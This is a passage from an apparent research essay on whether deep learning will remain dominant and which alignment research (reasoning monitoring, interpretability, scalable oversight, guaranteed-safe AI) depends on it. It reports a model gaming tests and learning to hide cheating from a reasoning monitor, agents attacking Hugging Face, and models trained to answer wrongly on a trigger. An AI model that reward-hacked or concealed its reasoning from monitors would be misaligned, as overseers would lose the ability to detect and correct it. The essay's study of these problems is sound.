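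Researchers at the leading laboratories expect less to change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaled-up versions of current systems will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI systems across the industry are starting to improve their own successors, which leaves little time to wait for a new paradigm.

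The most direct forecast came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who talked to Patel in October 2025. He expected people to still be training enormous neural networks by gradient descent in ten years, with some changes in design. He based this on the previous ten years. The transformer didn't exist in 2015, but the leading systems were already large neural networks trained in the same basic way. The same reasoning would have failed in 2012, because the field had no deep learning ten years earlier.

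| Researcher | What he expects to be replaced | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | LLMs as the route to human-level AI | Neural networks and gradient descent |
| Sutskever | The present way of training large models | Neural networks, as far as he has said |
| Sutton | The split between training and use | Neural networks, probably with modified gradient descent |
| Marcus | Neural networks as the whole system | Neural networks as one part |
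| Hassabis | Perhaps nothing, though he expects additions | Present systems, at least as a component |
| Karpathy | Details of network design | Neural networks and gradient descent |

Only Marcus expects something that could end deep learning's dominance, and even his hybrid would end it only if the symbolic part were the hardest to replace. This is decent evidence that deep learning will last, but weaker than six independent opinions would be, because all of these people except Marcus built their careers on learning systems. Researchers who work on something entirely different are also rarely interviewed at length on popular podcasts.

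### What keeps deep learning in the lead

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is deep learning, which unsuitable hardware held back for decades. Researchers knew about backpropagation in the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to the many multiplications that large networks require. Graphics chips, originally designed for video games, were much better at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker writes, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

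Deep learning now benefits from the same effect. Suppose a new method needs only a third as many operations as a transformer to reach the same result. If the transformer runs at 40% of a chip's top speed and the new method at 4%, the new method takes more than three times as long. A researcher who measured time or cost would conclude that it was worse. Designing a chip suited to it would take years, and few companies would pay for one until the method had worked well on existing chips.

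However, the chips are suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which methods other than deep learning can also do. The hardware therefore protects deep learning much less from rivals such as evolution strategies, which run well on graphics chips, than from rivals such as spiking networks with local learning rules, which mostly don't.

Software adds to deep learning's advantage. Standard tools such as PyTorch calculate gradients automatically, so a researcher can define a new network's layers and start training it the same day. A researcher whose method isn't differentiable has to build much more from scratch.

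Money and staff also favor LLMs. AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first round, a large sum for a new company, but Meta invested about 14 times as much in Scale AI in 2025, $14.3 billion according to Storyboard18. That deal brought in the leaders of Meta's new superintelligence division. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that Meta's new recruits focused entirely on LLMs and that staying at the company had become politically difficult, although Mark Zuckerberg supported his research. Money.bg's *Един от създателите на технологията зад ChatGPT е убеден*, which relays an article from Quartz, describes models of the physical world as still a side bet in early 2026, with the largest sums going to companies that build language models. TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, thought the spending on scaling was "misplaced" because nobody had made a comparable effort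 to understand the systems.

The simplest reason for deep learning's lead is that it keeps improving. Alexander argues that new paradigms have usually been useful because the old ones could no longer turn extra computing power into better results. As long as LLMs can still do this, laboratories don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one.

These causes would fade at different speeds. Chips, software and skills would keep the field using deep learning for some years after a better method appeared, whereas continued improvement gives laboratories a reason to stay with deep learning only while it lasts. Investment is also hard to interpret as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, counts it among the more informative signals for forecasters because investors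 have their own money at stake. But investors are betting on profits, and a company can make good profits from LLMs for years even if LLMs never lead to AGI. Their money also helps to bring about the outcome they are betting on, so treating it as both a cause of deep learning's success and independent evidence for that success would be double counting.

### What could end it

Returns to scale do fall. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by only about 11%. If a training run costs $1 billion and chips get no cheaper, three more tenfold increases would bring the cost to $1 trillion, which no company could pay. Cheaper chips and better algorithms postpone the problem, but spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy.

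A slowdown alone would not end deep learning's lead, because another approach would still have to outperform it. Companies that could no longer afford bigger networks would most likely look for more efficient ones. According to The Decoder, the faults that critics cite in the AAAI report include poor planning over long periods, no learning after training, and no structured memory of past events. Researchers are trying to fix all three within neural networks.

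In June 2026, LeCun warned that AI laboratories face a "big bubble explosion" unless they charge more (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He had an interest in saying so because he was raising money for his own alternative, but the risk is real for companies that sell their models below cost.

It is much less clear that a crash would help a successor. Investors who had just lost money on AI would probably first cut their funding for speculative AI companies such as AMI, which has said it will begin with pure research. The crash would also leave many cheap graphics chips, which suit neural networks. But at those prices, university researchers and small companies could afford experiments that only the largest laboratories can run today. A crash might therefore delay a successor by several years and then make one more likely.

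New companies are challenging LLMs more directly. Besides AMI and Safe Superintelligence, they include World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded to build models of three-dimensional space. But all three are working on other uses of neural networks or other ways of training them. Investors have started to fund alternatives to LLMs on a large scale, but not yet alternatives to deep learning, so most of these investments will extend deep learning's lead if they succeed.

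### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research could end deep learning's lead or extend it. An AI system that can run experiments could test hundreds of ideas that no human researcher has time for, including ones from outside deep learning. It could also improve neural networks so quickly that no other approach catches up.

If researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding and adopting a successor to deep learning, it has a 60% chance of remaining dominant for ten years (0.95^10). If automation triples the effective amount of work on alternatives after three years, the yearly chance of a successor rises to about 14%, and the chance that deep learning lasts all ten years drops to 29% (0.95^24). But if deep learning also improves three times as fast, a successor would have to outperform much better systems, and the yearly chance might stay near 5%.

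Automating AI research probably favours deep learning in the short run. Companies that own the AI systems want better versions of their own products, and the systems are best at existing methods because they were trained on existing papers and code. Small changes to a network also give quick, clear results, whereas a new paradigm may perform worse than the old one for years. As automated research becomes cheaper, it could start to favour alternatives to deep learning, because a laboratory could assign a thousand unlikely ideas to machines without taking any researcher off the main project.

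AI laboratories report that they are quickly automating their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

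Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners revise scenarios with long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is about half that threshold, but the two figures may not be comparable, because leading a piece of work under supervision may be a lower bar than substantially automating it.

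Automating a large share of the work also speeds up research less than one might expect. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). People still have to choose the questions, check the results and wait for experiments to finish.

AI-driven progress in AI research can sustain itself only if each improvement arrives at least as quickly as the last. Suppose AI systems become twice as good at research in 12 months, and this makes research 1.25 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, because the easiest improvements are gone, it will take 12 × 1.5/1.25, or 14.4 months, so progress slows despite the AI systems' help. If research instead became twice as fast, the next doubling would take nine months.

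There is no good evidence that AI has reached that point. Help Net Security reports that humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Overall progress hasn't clearly accelerated either. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and its top score rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two-point difference could easily be noise, although an early feedback loop might not show up in the index yet.

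Safety problems have also interrupted the loop. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

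A ban on tool use directly affects automated research because an agent without tools can't run experiments. But the pauses gave rival methods little time to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only days after restarting its largest run, and Anthropic released a new flagship model later that month. Most researchers would probably oppose a much longer pause. In the AAAI survey, 70% of those who answered disagreed that research should pause until safety mechanisms were in place.

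Repeated pauses could still change laboratories' methods. The agents learned much of their behaviour from rewards, so companies will have a strong reason to replace this kind of training if they can't make it safe. They could do so without giving up neural networks. A method outside deep learning would benefit only if people thought it easier to control, and its developers would have to demonstrate that on systems as capable as the ones they would replace.

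### How quickly a successor could take over

Alexander disagrees with the common assumption that a successor to deep learning would put AGI further away because laboratories would have to start again. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks laboratories spent most of that time building up to a large enough scale, which they have now reached. If a new paradigm appears in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to commit to it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

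He expects the same if LLMs stop improving before anyone has a clear successor. After a few months of confusion, laboratories would try proposals that researchers had already made. One would work, and progress would resume where it had stopped, at about the same rate. On this view, the trend in LLMs is the best guide to AGI even for someone who believes that LLMs will never become AGI.

History gives the argument some support. More than 25 years passed between the spread of backpropagation and the ImageNet result, largely because computers were too slow and there was too little data. Once the hardware existed, computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. Google was using a transformer in its search engine by 2019, two years after publishing the design. Both switches happened when laboratories had far less money and computing power than they have now.

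But a successor to deep learning would benefit from existing computing power only if it ran well on existing chips. If someone found a better rule for changing a neural network's weights, a laboratory could probably start a large training run within months. For a method that needs neuromorphic chips, companies would first have to design the chips, manufacture them in large numbers and build data centres around them, which would take several years even with unlimited money. By Hooker's argument, the delay would be longest for the methods that differ most from deep learning.

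"A few months of confusion" also seems optimistic. Mamba ran well on ordinary chips, but nearly two years after its release Moonshot AI and MiniMax were still making opposite choices about hybrid designs. Those companies were in no hurry, and a laboratory whose progress had stalled would work faster, but it would also have more proposals to test. If 20 looked promising and a serious test of each took 3% of the laboratory's annual computing budget, testing them all would use 60% of it.

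Some successors would need experience that money can't buy quickly. Sutton's agents learn from the results of their own actions, and a robot can't gain ten years of experience in a week. Simulation helps when programmers can simulate the task accurately, as in a game, but it helps less when the agent has to deal with people. LeCun's approach has less of this problem because it can learn from video, which is already plentiful, but AMI hasn't announced a date for its first model.

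Alexander is therefore probably right about successors that use the same chips and similar data, which could take over within a year or two of a convincing demonstration. A more radical successor could plausibly take five years or more. It would delay AGI only if deep learning stopped improving in the meantime, because otherwise laboratories would keep using deep learning until the new method was ready.

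Alexander's argument also affects forecasts that deep learning will last. Anyone who expects it to survive because of its chips, software and trained staff has to believe that switching to a new method is slow, which conflicts with the view that a change of paradigm wouldn't delay AGI. If Alexander is right that switching is fast, deep learning may lose its lead only a year or two after the first convincing results from a new method.

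## How far alignment research depends on deep learning

If a successor could replace deep learning within a year or two, alignment researchers would have about that long to find out which of their results still applied. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plan, and the first is that the current paradigm will continue.

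### Google DeepMind's assumption

This assumption is that the present way of building the most advanced systems will remain "the dominant approach to increasing AI capability" for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues define that approach as adding computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. This definition is broader than deep learning. Their two examples of what would break the assumption are systems that hardly learn at all and copies of human minds in software, so a switch to evolution strategies would not break it. Their plan is narrower because it concentrates on abilities that large models acquire through gradient descent, so some of its methods could stop working even if the assumption held.

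The assumption would be false if progress stalled before AI became dangerous, or if another paradigm replaced the current one. Shah and colleagues argue that a stall is unlikely because the inputs to AI progress are growing. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and an outside analysis found that electricity, chips and data could sustain this growth until 2030, when a single run might use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. The computation a language model needs for a given result has also halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. Shah and colleagues also consider replacement unlikely because money and skills are already committed to the current paradigm, investors have little incentive to fund alternatives while progress continues, and no rival is mature. They concede that rising costs could push investors towards something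 cheaper.

The case against replacement therefore depends on the case against a stall. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a stall over ten years, and a successor has a 40% chance of taking over after a stall but only a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a successor is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%, or 19%, nearly twice the 10% estimate that assumes progress continues.

Shah and colleagues expect a stall in deep learning to do little harm to their plan, because AI that has stopped improving needs fewer new safeguards. That is true only if no other approach replaces deep learning. If one does, they write, many of the paper's plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to reconsider the whole approach.

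In return, the assumption lets them leave a lot out. They want safeguards that developers could quickly add to today's training process, in case powerful AI arrives by 2030. They plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave for later the dangers specific to superintelligence and to systems that edit their own weights.

Shah and colleagues also defer work on goal drift. A system that learned a great deal while in use might revise its concepts so much that the goals from its training changed meaning, as with MIRI's diamond-making computer after its model of physics changed. They judged that the models of early 2025 learned too little in use for this to happen, and cited Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles as a measure of the missing skill. Eighteen months of progress on those puzzles has greatly weakened this reason. Their other reason was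 that transformers have less capacity for long step-by-step computation because they are designed to train in parallel. A new deep learning architecture could remove that limit.

### What each kind of research needs

Some alignment research would fail long before deep learning ended, and some would survive almost any change of method.

| What has to be true | Research that needs it | What would undermine it |
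|---|---|---|
| Models reason in readable text | Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Hidden reasoning, even inside a transformer |
| AI is a neural network trained by gradient descent | Interpretability; most training on human feedback | A program without a network, or perhaps a new learning rule |
| AI learns from data | Supervising systems more capable than the supervisor; goals that generalise wrongly | A system whose designers write its knowledge and goals by hand |
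| Nothing about the method | Agent foundations; much governance work | Mistaken premises about agents or institutions |

The boundaries are a little blurred. For example, human ratings would be just as useful if developers used evolution strategies to train a network on them. The work in the first row is the most vulnerable because companies have an ordinary commercial reason to remove what it depends on.

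### Reasoning that people can read

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, supervisors can inspect that reasoning. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that was learning to program. The learner sometimes cheated, for example by making a program exit before the tests could run. A monitor that saw only the learner's actions caught about 60% of cases of the main kinds of cheating, and one that also read its reasoning caught about 95%. But when the researchers penalised the learner for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

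Writing out reasoning is slow, since a model may produce thousands of tokens for one question. Normally, a model converts the list of numbers from its last layer into a word, which becomes the next input. For most of its reasoning, a latent reasoning model skips the conversion and feeds the numbers straight back in, so there is no text of those steps to read.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, on two small language models. Each model took six hidden steps before answering. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models gave nearly the same answers without these steps.

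The steps did matter for arithmetic word problems. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden step into the words it most resembled and found 30, then 40, then 70, the intermediate results in the right order. When the models answered correctly, this kind of search recovered a full correct line of reasoning in up to 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model.

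That search requires knowing the right reasoning in advance, which a supervisor usually wouldn't. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also generated candidate explanations and tested each one by changing the question and checking whether the hidden steps changed as the explanation predicted. They could verify an explanation for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. Failure to verify an explanation is thus a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but supervisors would know least about the reasoning behind wrong answers, which concern them most.

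*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a dedicated decoder that turns its hidden steps into text. On about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every intermediate result in order, which was more often than with any earlier method in the comparison. When the researchers edited a number in a question, the decoded reasoning usually changed to match, and the answer followed that reasoning far more often than with the earlier methods. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that hidden steps are faithful, compressed versions of written ones, because the network's internal activity looks similar in both cases. Similarity alone doesn't show that the model relies on the similar activity, a point also made by the title of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026).

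This is better news than one might have expected, but Coconut and CODI learned from worked solutions, so it is not surprising that their hidden steps resemble them. That reason to expect readable steps would not apply to a model that learned to reason purely from rewards. Cost will probably decide how soon this matters. With the larger of the two base models, CODI got 56.0% of the arithmetic problems right using about 13 tokens per answer, while ordinary written reasoning got 59.4% using about 30. If hidden reasoning catches up on harder tasks, companies could save a lot of money by adopting it while still using transformers.

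### Interpretability outside the transformer

Interpretability researchers have already moved their methods from one network design to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the study of circuits, groups of connected parts that do a particular job, began in convolutional networks for images and was later adapted to transformers. Researchers can now use recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV to test whether methods developed for transformers work on other designs.

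Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer methods on them. One was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity. They calculated the list as follows:

steering vector = average activity when the model shows a behaviour − average activity when it doesn't

One study compared Mamba with a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in the transformer, and had little effect on flattery in either. Adding a vector to the memory state of recurrent models also changed their behaviour, which gives researchers another place to intervene.

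The result most relevant to safety came from models that the team had trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and incorrectly when it mentioned "Bob". A simple classifier trained on Mamba's internal activity with easy Alice questions could often identify the right answer to hard Bob questions, even though the model's output was wrong. Given one true and one false statement, the classifier would rank the true one higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method worked on the comparable transformer.

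In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers and Mamba models learn the same concepts. Single neurons are a poor basis for comparison because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are small extra networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a punctuation mark. For each feature in Pythia, a small transformer, the researchers found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

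Autoencoders trained on Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent model, had an average similarity of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.76 for two copies of Pythia that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on the same copy. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent model therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 more than retraining the same transformer did. Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba's circuits for continuing repeated sequences are much like those of transformers, but Mamba stores information about a token one position late.

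The near-perfect matches were mostly simple features, though, such as single words or digits. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Looking for signs of deception would require complex features, so the average may somewhat overstate how well the relevant features match.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a match of 99.98% in a more recent comparison, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, but the figure means very little. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. No pair scored above 0.41. They counted any pair above 0.35 as aligned, a cut-off they chose after seeing the scores, and did not compare the results with random pairs. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score about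 0.38 by chance.

These experiments mostly examined activity that flows between layers, which is arranged similarly in both designs. A recurrent model also writes to a memory state, and the usual autoencoder can't produce a substitute for what it writes. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) redesigns the autoencoder to do this. In the recurrent layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, each token adds to the memory a table of numbers formed by multiplying one list by another. Young's features have the same form, so Young could replace what the model wrote with a single feature and see how much the final output changed.

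In the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested, the substitute disturbed the output less than deleting the entry did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In a version of Mamba, the figure was 88.1%. But deletion is an easy baseline to beat. The substitute cut the typical disturbance from 1.09 to 0.40 in one layer, but by only about 30% in two others. On a Qwen3.5 model five times as large, the same method did no better than chance. So the idea behind the tool carried over quickly, but making it work on large models would take more research.

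All of these experiments used models trained by gradient descent, so even the largest change stayed within deep learning. An easy next step would be to use the same tools on a network trained by evolution strategies, such as Sarkar and colleagues' integer model. If the tools worked there too, that would suggest they depend more on the network than on how it was trained.

### Supervising what learns from data

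Two problems in alignment research do not depend on whether systems are trained by gradient descent. The first is that any system that learns needs feedback on its performance, and someone has to supply it even when the system is better at the task than they are. Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. The second, related problem is that a system may learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, as the network in the tank parable did when it learned to recognise sunny weather instead of tanks.

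In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT measured how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where a gap of 400 points means the weaker player scores about one point in eleven games. Language models of different strengths played four oversight games. In one, a model tried to hide a flaw in a program and another tried to find it.

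"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that oversight of a system 400 Elo points stronger in general ability than its overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games. These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, each checking one slightly stronger than itself. The games are crude, and the estimates come from LLMs. But the method needs only a rating for each side, so researchers could repeat it with any kind of AI that can play the games.

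### Research that assumes nothing about the method

Results from agent foundations, the mathematical programme that MIRI began in 2014, should apply however people build AI. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of this sort in 2025. They showed that if an agent can reach a wide range of goals requiring many steps, with a limited rate of failure, its choices must contain an accurate model of its surroundings. They also gave a procedure for extracting the model by asking the agent to choose between carefully designed goals. The longer the sequences of goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the model must be.

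Nothing in the proof refers to neural networks, so it would also apply to a successor to deep learning. But the proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its environment, which is rarely true outside games. It also shows only that the agent can predict the effects of its actions. It doesn't show how to locate "diamond" or "human" in those predictions, which was the problem MIRI started from.

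Governance work varies more in how much it depends on deep learning than its place in the table suggests. Rules on legal liability, accident reporting and whistleblower protection would apply to every kind of AI, but rules based on computing power would not. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which makes sense only if dangerous models need enormous training runs.

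### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs will never become superintelligent but that another learning algorithm will. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as roughly 100 million repeating units running much the same learning process. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. It was also good enough, without modification, for people to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the savannah.

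Byrnes guesses that a system of this kind could train from scratch on about one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022. If the largest runs of that year took about 10^25 operations, this would be 10^22, a million times less than the lowest of Cotra's estimates. He thinks superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years, once the method had produced any result that clearly pointed towards AGI. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to build it. He thinks AGI itself is "probably 5–25 years" away.

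Byrnes accepts that technologies worth a fortune rarely stay undiscovered for long, but gives exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find. If Alpoge and Claude's proof holds up, solving the problem did depend on finding the right idea, but an LLM helped to find it. That would be some evidence against Byrnes's expectation that LLMs would contribute to the search for a new paradigm only as ordinary research tools do.

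The most serious objection is that a weak version of the new method would come before the strong one. The brain evolved in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so researchers would probably work out how it works one piece at a time too. They could combine early versions with LLMs and run them in the huge data centres that already exist, long before one chip was enough. AI would then go from below human ability to above it over several years, in public, as Go programs did.

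Byrnes replies that LLMs have raised expectations so high that nobody will notice the new method until it is nearly complete. LLMs become useful quickly by imitating people. A system that worked everything out for itself would look unimpressive for years, he argues, because whatever kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from producing impressive results. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without human games and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman.

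His reply explains why progress might look sudden, but not why it would need so little research. An early version that was a thousand times less efficient than the brain could still attract attention if a large company ran it. Byrnes also says he won't use the essay to defend his estimate of computing power or his belief that LLMs will fall short, so the argument is best read as describing what follows if both are true. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander draws the opposite lesson from the brain. He thinks AGI will probably use deep learning because it seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on computers.

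Byrnes has organised his research around this possibility. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he expects the parts of a brain-like AGI that matter for safety to resemble a known kind of reinforcement learning. The system would have a model of the world, a part that chooses actions and a part that estimates how good the results will be. Programmers would also have to write a reward function, which plays the role of inborn drives such as hunger and curiosity. The central problem in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* is what code to write for that function so that the system isn't indifferent to whether people live or die, and nobody knows the answer.

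In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Byrnes divides possible approaches to AGI safety into "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". For the second, he studies how the brain might produce compassion and the desire to follow norms, hoping that programmers could build something similar into AGI. In 2025 he turned from the neuroscience to the alignment problem, and he reports in *My AGI safety research* that this work felt slow and difficult.

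If he is right, monitoring written reasoning would be useless and most interpretability tools would need rebuilding. But the successor to deep learning he envisions would still learn from experience and reward, so supervising it and keeping its goals from generalising wrongly would remain problems, probably harder ones. A system that kept learning could fail a test for a dangerous ability and then acquire that ability within days.

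### Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, doubts that anyone should build highly capable agents before people know how to control them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would have no goals in the world. Later that year he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is. Another part would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability of each answer.

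Even an AI that only makes predictions could affect the world through its answers. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training that rewarded accuracy could encourage such answers. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens after the system answers, or ask the system only what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

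Critics of this kind of proposal have long argued that companies will build agents anyway because they are more useful. People can also easily turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action. Bengio's main reply is that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance were too high. This is a sensible use, but the guardrail would have to understand an action's consequences about as well as the agent does, which raises again the problem that Engels and colleagues measured. Scientist AI is also a move away from agents more than from deep learning, since its designers expect neural networks to do most of the calculation.

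Guaranteed-safe AI depends less on how the AI is built. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, described it in 2024. It needs a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI will affect, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's plan will lead only to those outcomes. The AI could be a neural network or something nobody has invented yet, because the verifier checks only the proof. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea.

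The usual criticism is that the proof covers the model and not the world:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

If a proof limits the probability of harm within the model to one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, the proof can only guarantee that the overall risk is below about 2%. Nobody has a model of human biology or politics that is close to accurate enough. Supporters of this approach reply that the system can account for uncertainty in the model and reject any plan that fails under a plausible alternative, and that engineers can begin with systems they understand well, such as power grids. This would probably work for a power grid, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its advice.

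### MIRI's turn to advocacy

MIRI no longer expects technical research of any kind to succeed in time. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication now took priority over research, and later that year its agent foundations team left to continue its work elsewhere. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

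*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on deep learning more than MIRI's work on agent foundations did. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that developers grow their systems by gradient descent without understanding the result, and they predict extinction if somebody builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques. Their prediction would not cover a successor to deep learning that people understood much better, but neither expects one before somebody builds superintelligence.

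Most critics of the plan say that governments will never agree to a halt, because each would fear that the others would cheat. MIRI replies that countries have limited dangerous technologies before, and that advanced AI would be easier to police than it sounds because it needs many specialised chips from very few suppliers. This reply is strong for LLMs but weak for the successor to LLMs that Byrnes expects. In late 2025 MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundred times the 10^22 in the calculation above. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods. Byrnes thinks that regulating people who experiment with toy models and publish the results is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

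## From a forecast to research priorities

Byrnes is preparing for a successor to deep learning, while Google DeepMind assumes in its safety plan that none will arrive soon. Besides the forecast that deep learning will probably last, a funder choosing between these kinds of work needs to estimate when AGI will arrive, how much present work would matter in each case, and how much that work would help with another kind of AI. A simple model can combine these guesses and show which ones matter, though its results will be only as good as the guesses.

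### Four numbers

The model has two cases: AGI arrives within ten years, or it arrives later. It uses four numbers:

- *q* is the chance that AGI arrives within ten years.
- *p*₁ is the chance that AGI is based on deep learning if it arrives within ten years.
- *p*₂ is the chance that AGI is based on deep learning if it arrives later.
- *L* is how many times more an hour of present alignment work matters in the sooner case than in the later one.

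All the values below are illustrative. Suppose *q* is 0.2, *p*₁ is 0.95, *p*₂ is 0.5 and *L* is 10, which was Christiano's guess in 2016. The chance that AGI is based on deep learning is then:

*q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₂ = 0.19 + 0.40 = 59%

To take account of how much present work matters, we multiply the sooner case by *L*:

weight on deep learning = *L* × *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₂ = 1.9 + 0.4 = 2.3

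weight on other methods = *L* × *q* × (1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*₂) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5

Someone who thinks there is a 41% chance that AGI will use another method should still give deep learning 82% of the weight (2.3 out of a total of 2.8), because in most cases where AGI uses another method, it arrives late, when present work matters less.

The result is fairly robust. If a late AGI were certain not to use deep learning, the weight on deep learning would still be 68%. Lowering *p*₁ to 0.85 gives 75%, and lowering *L* to 3 gives 69%.

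### Dividing the effort

An 82% probability that deep learning will remain dominant justifies giving it 82% of research effort only if additional work has diminishing returns. If every hour of research achieved as much as the one before, the whole field should work on deep learning, just as a gambler offered equal odds on two horses should bet everything on the favourite.

Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the effort on a topic achieves the same amount. Then:

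total benefit = 0.82 × log(effort on deep learning) + 0.18 × log(effort on other methods)

If returns to research are logarithmic, an extra researcher on a topic is worth the topic's weight divided by the number already working on it. With 100 researchers split 90 to 10 between deep learning and other methods, one more is worth 0.82/90 on deep learning and 0.18/10 on other methods, about twice as much. Moving researchers to other methods therefore helps until the split reaches 82 to 18, where the two values are equal, and in general the best split is proportional to the weights.

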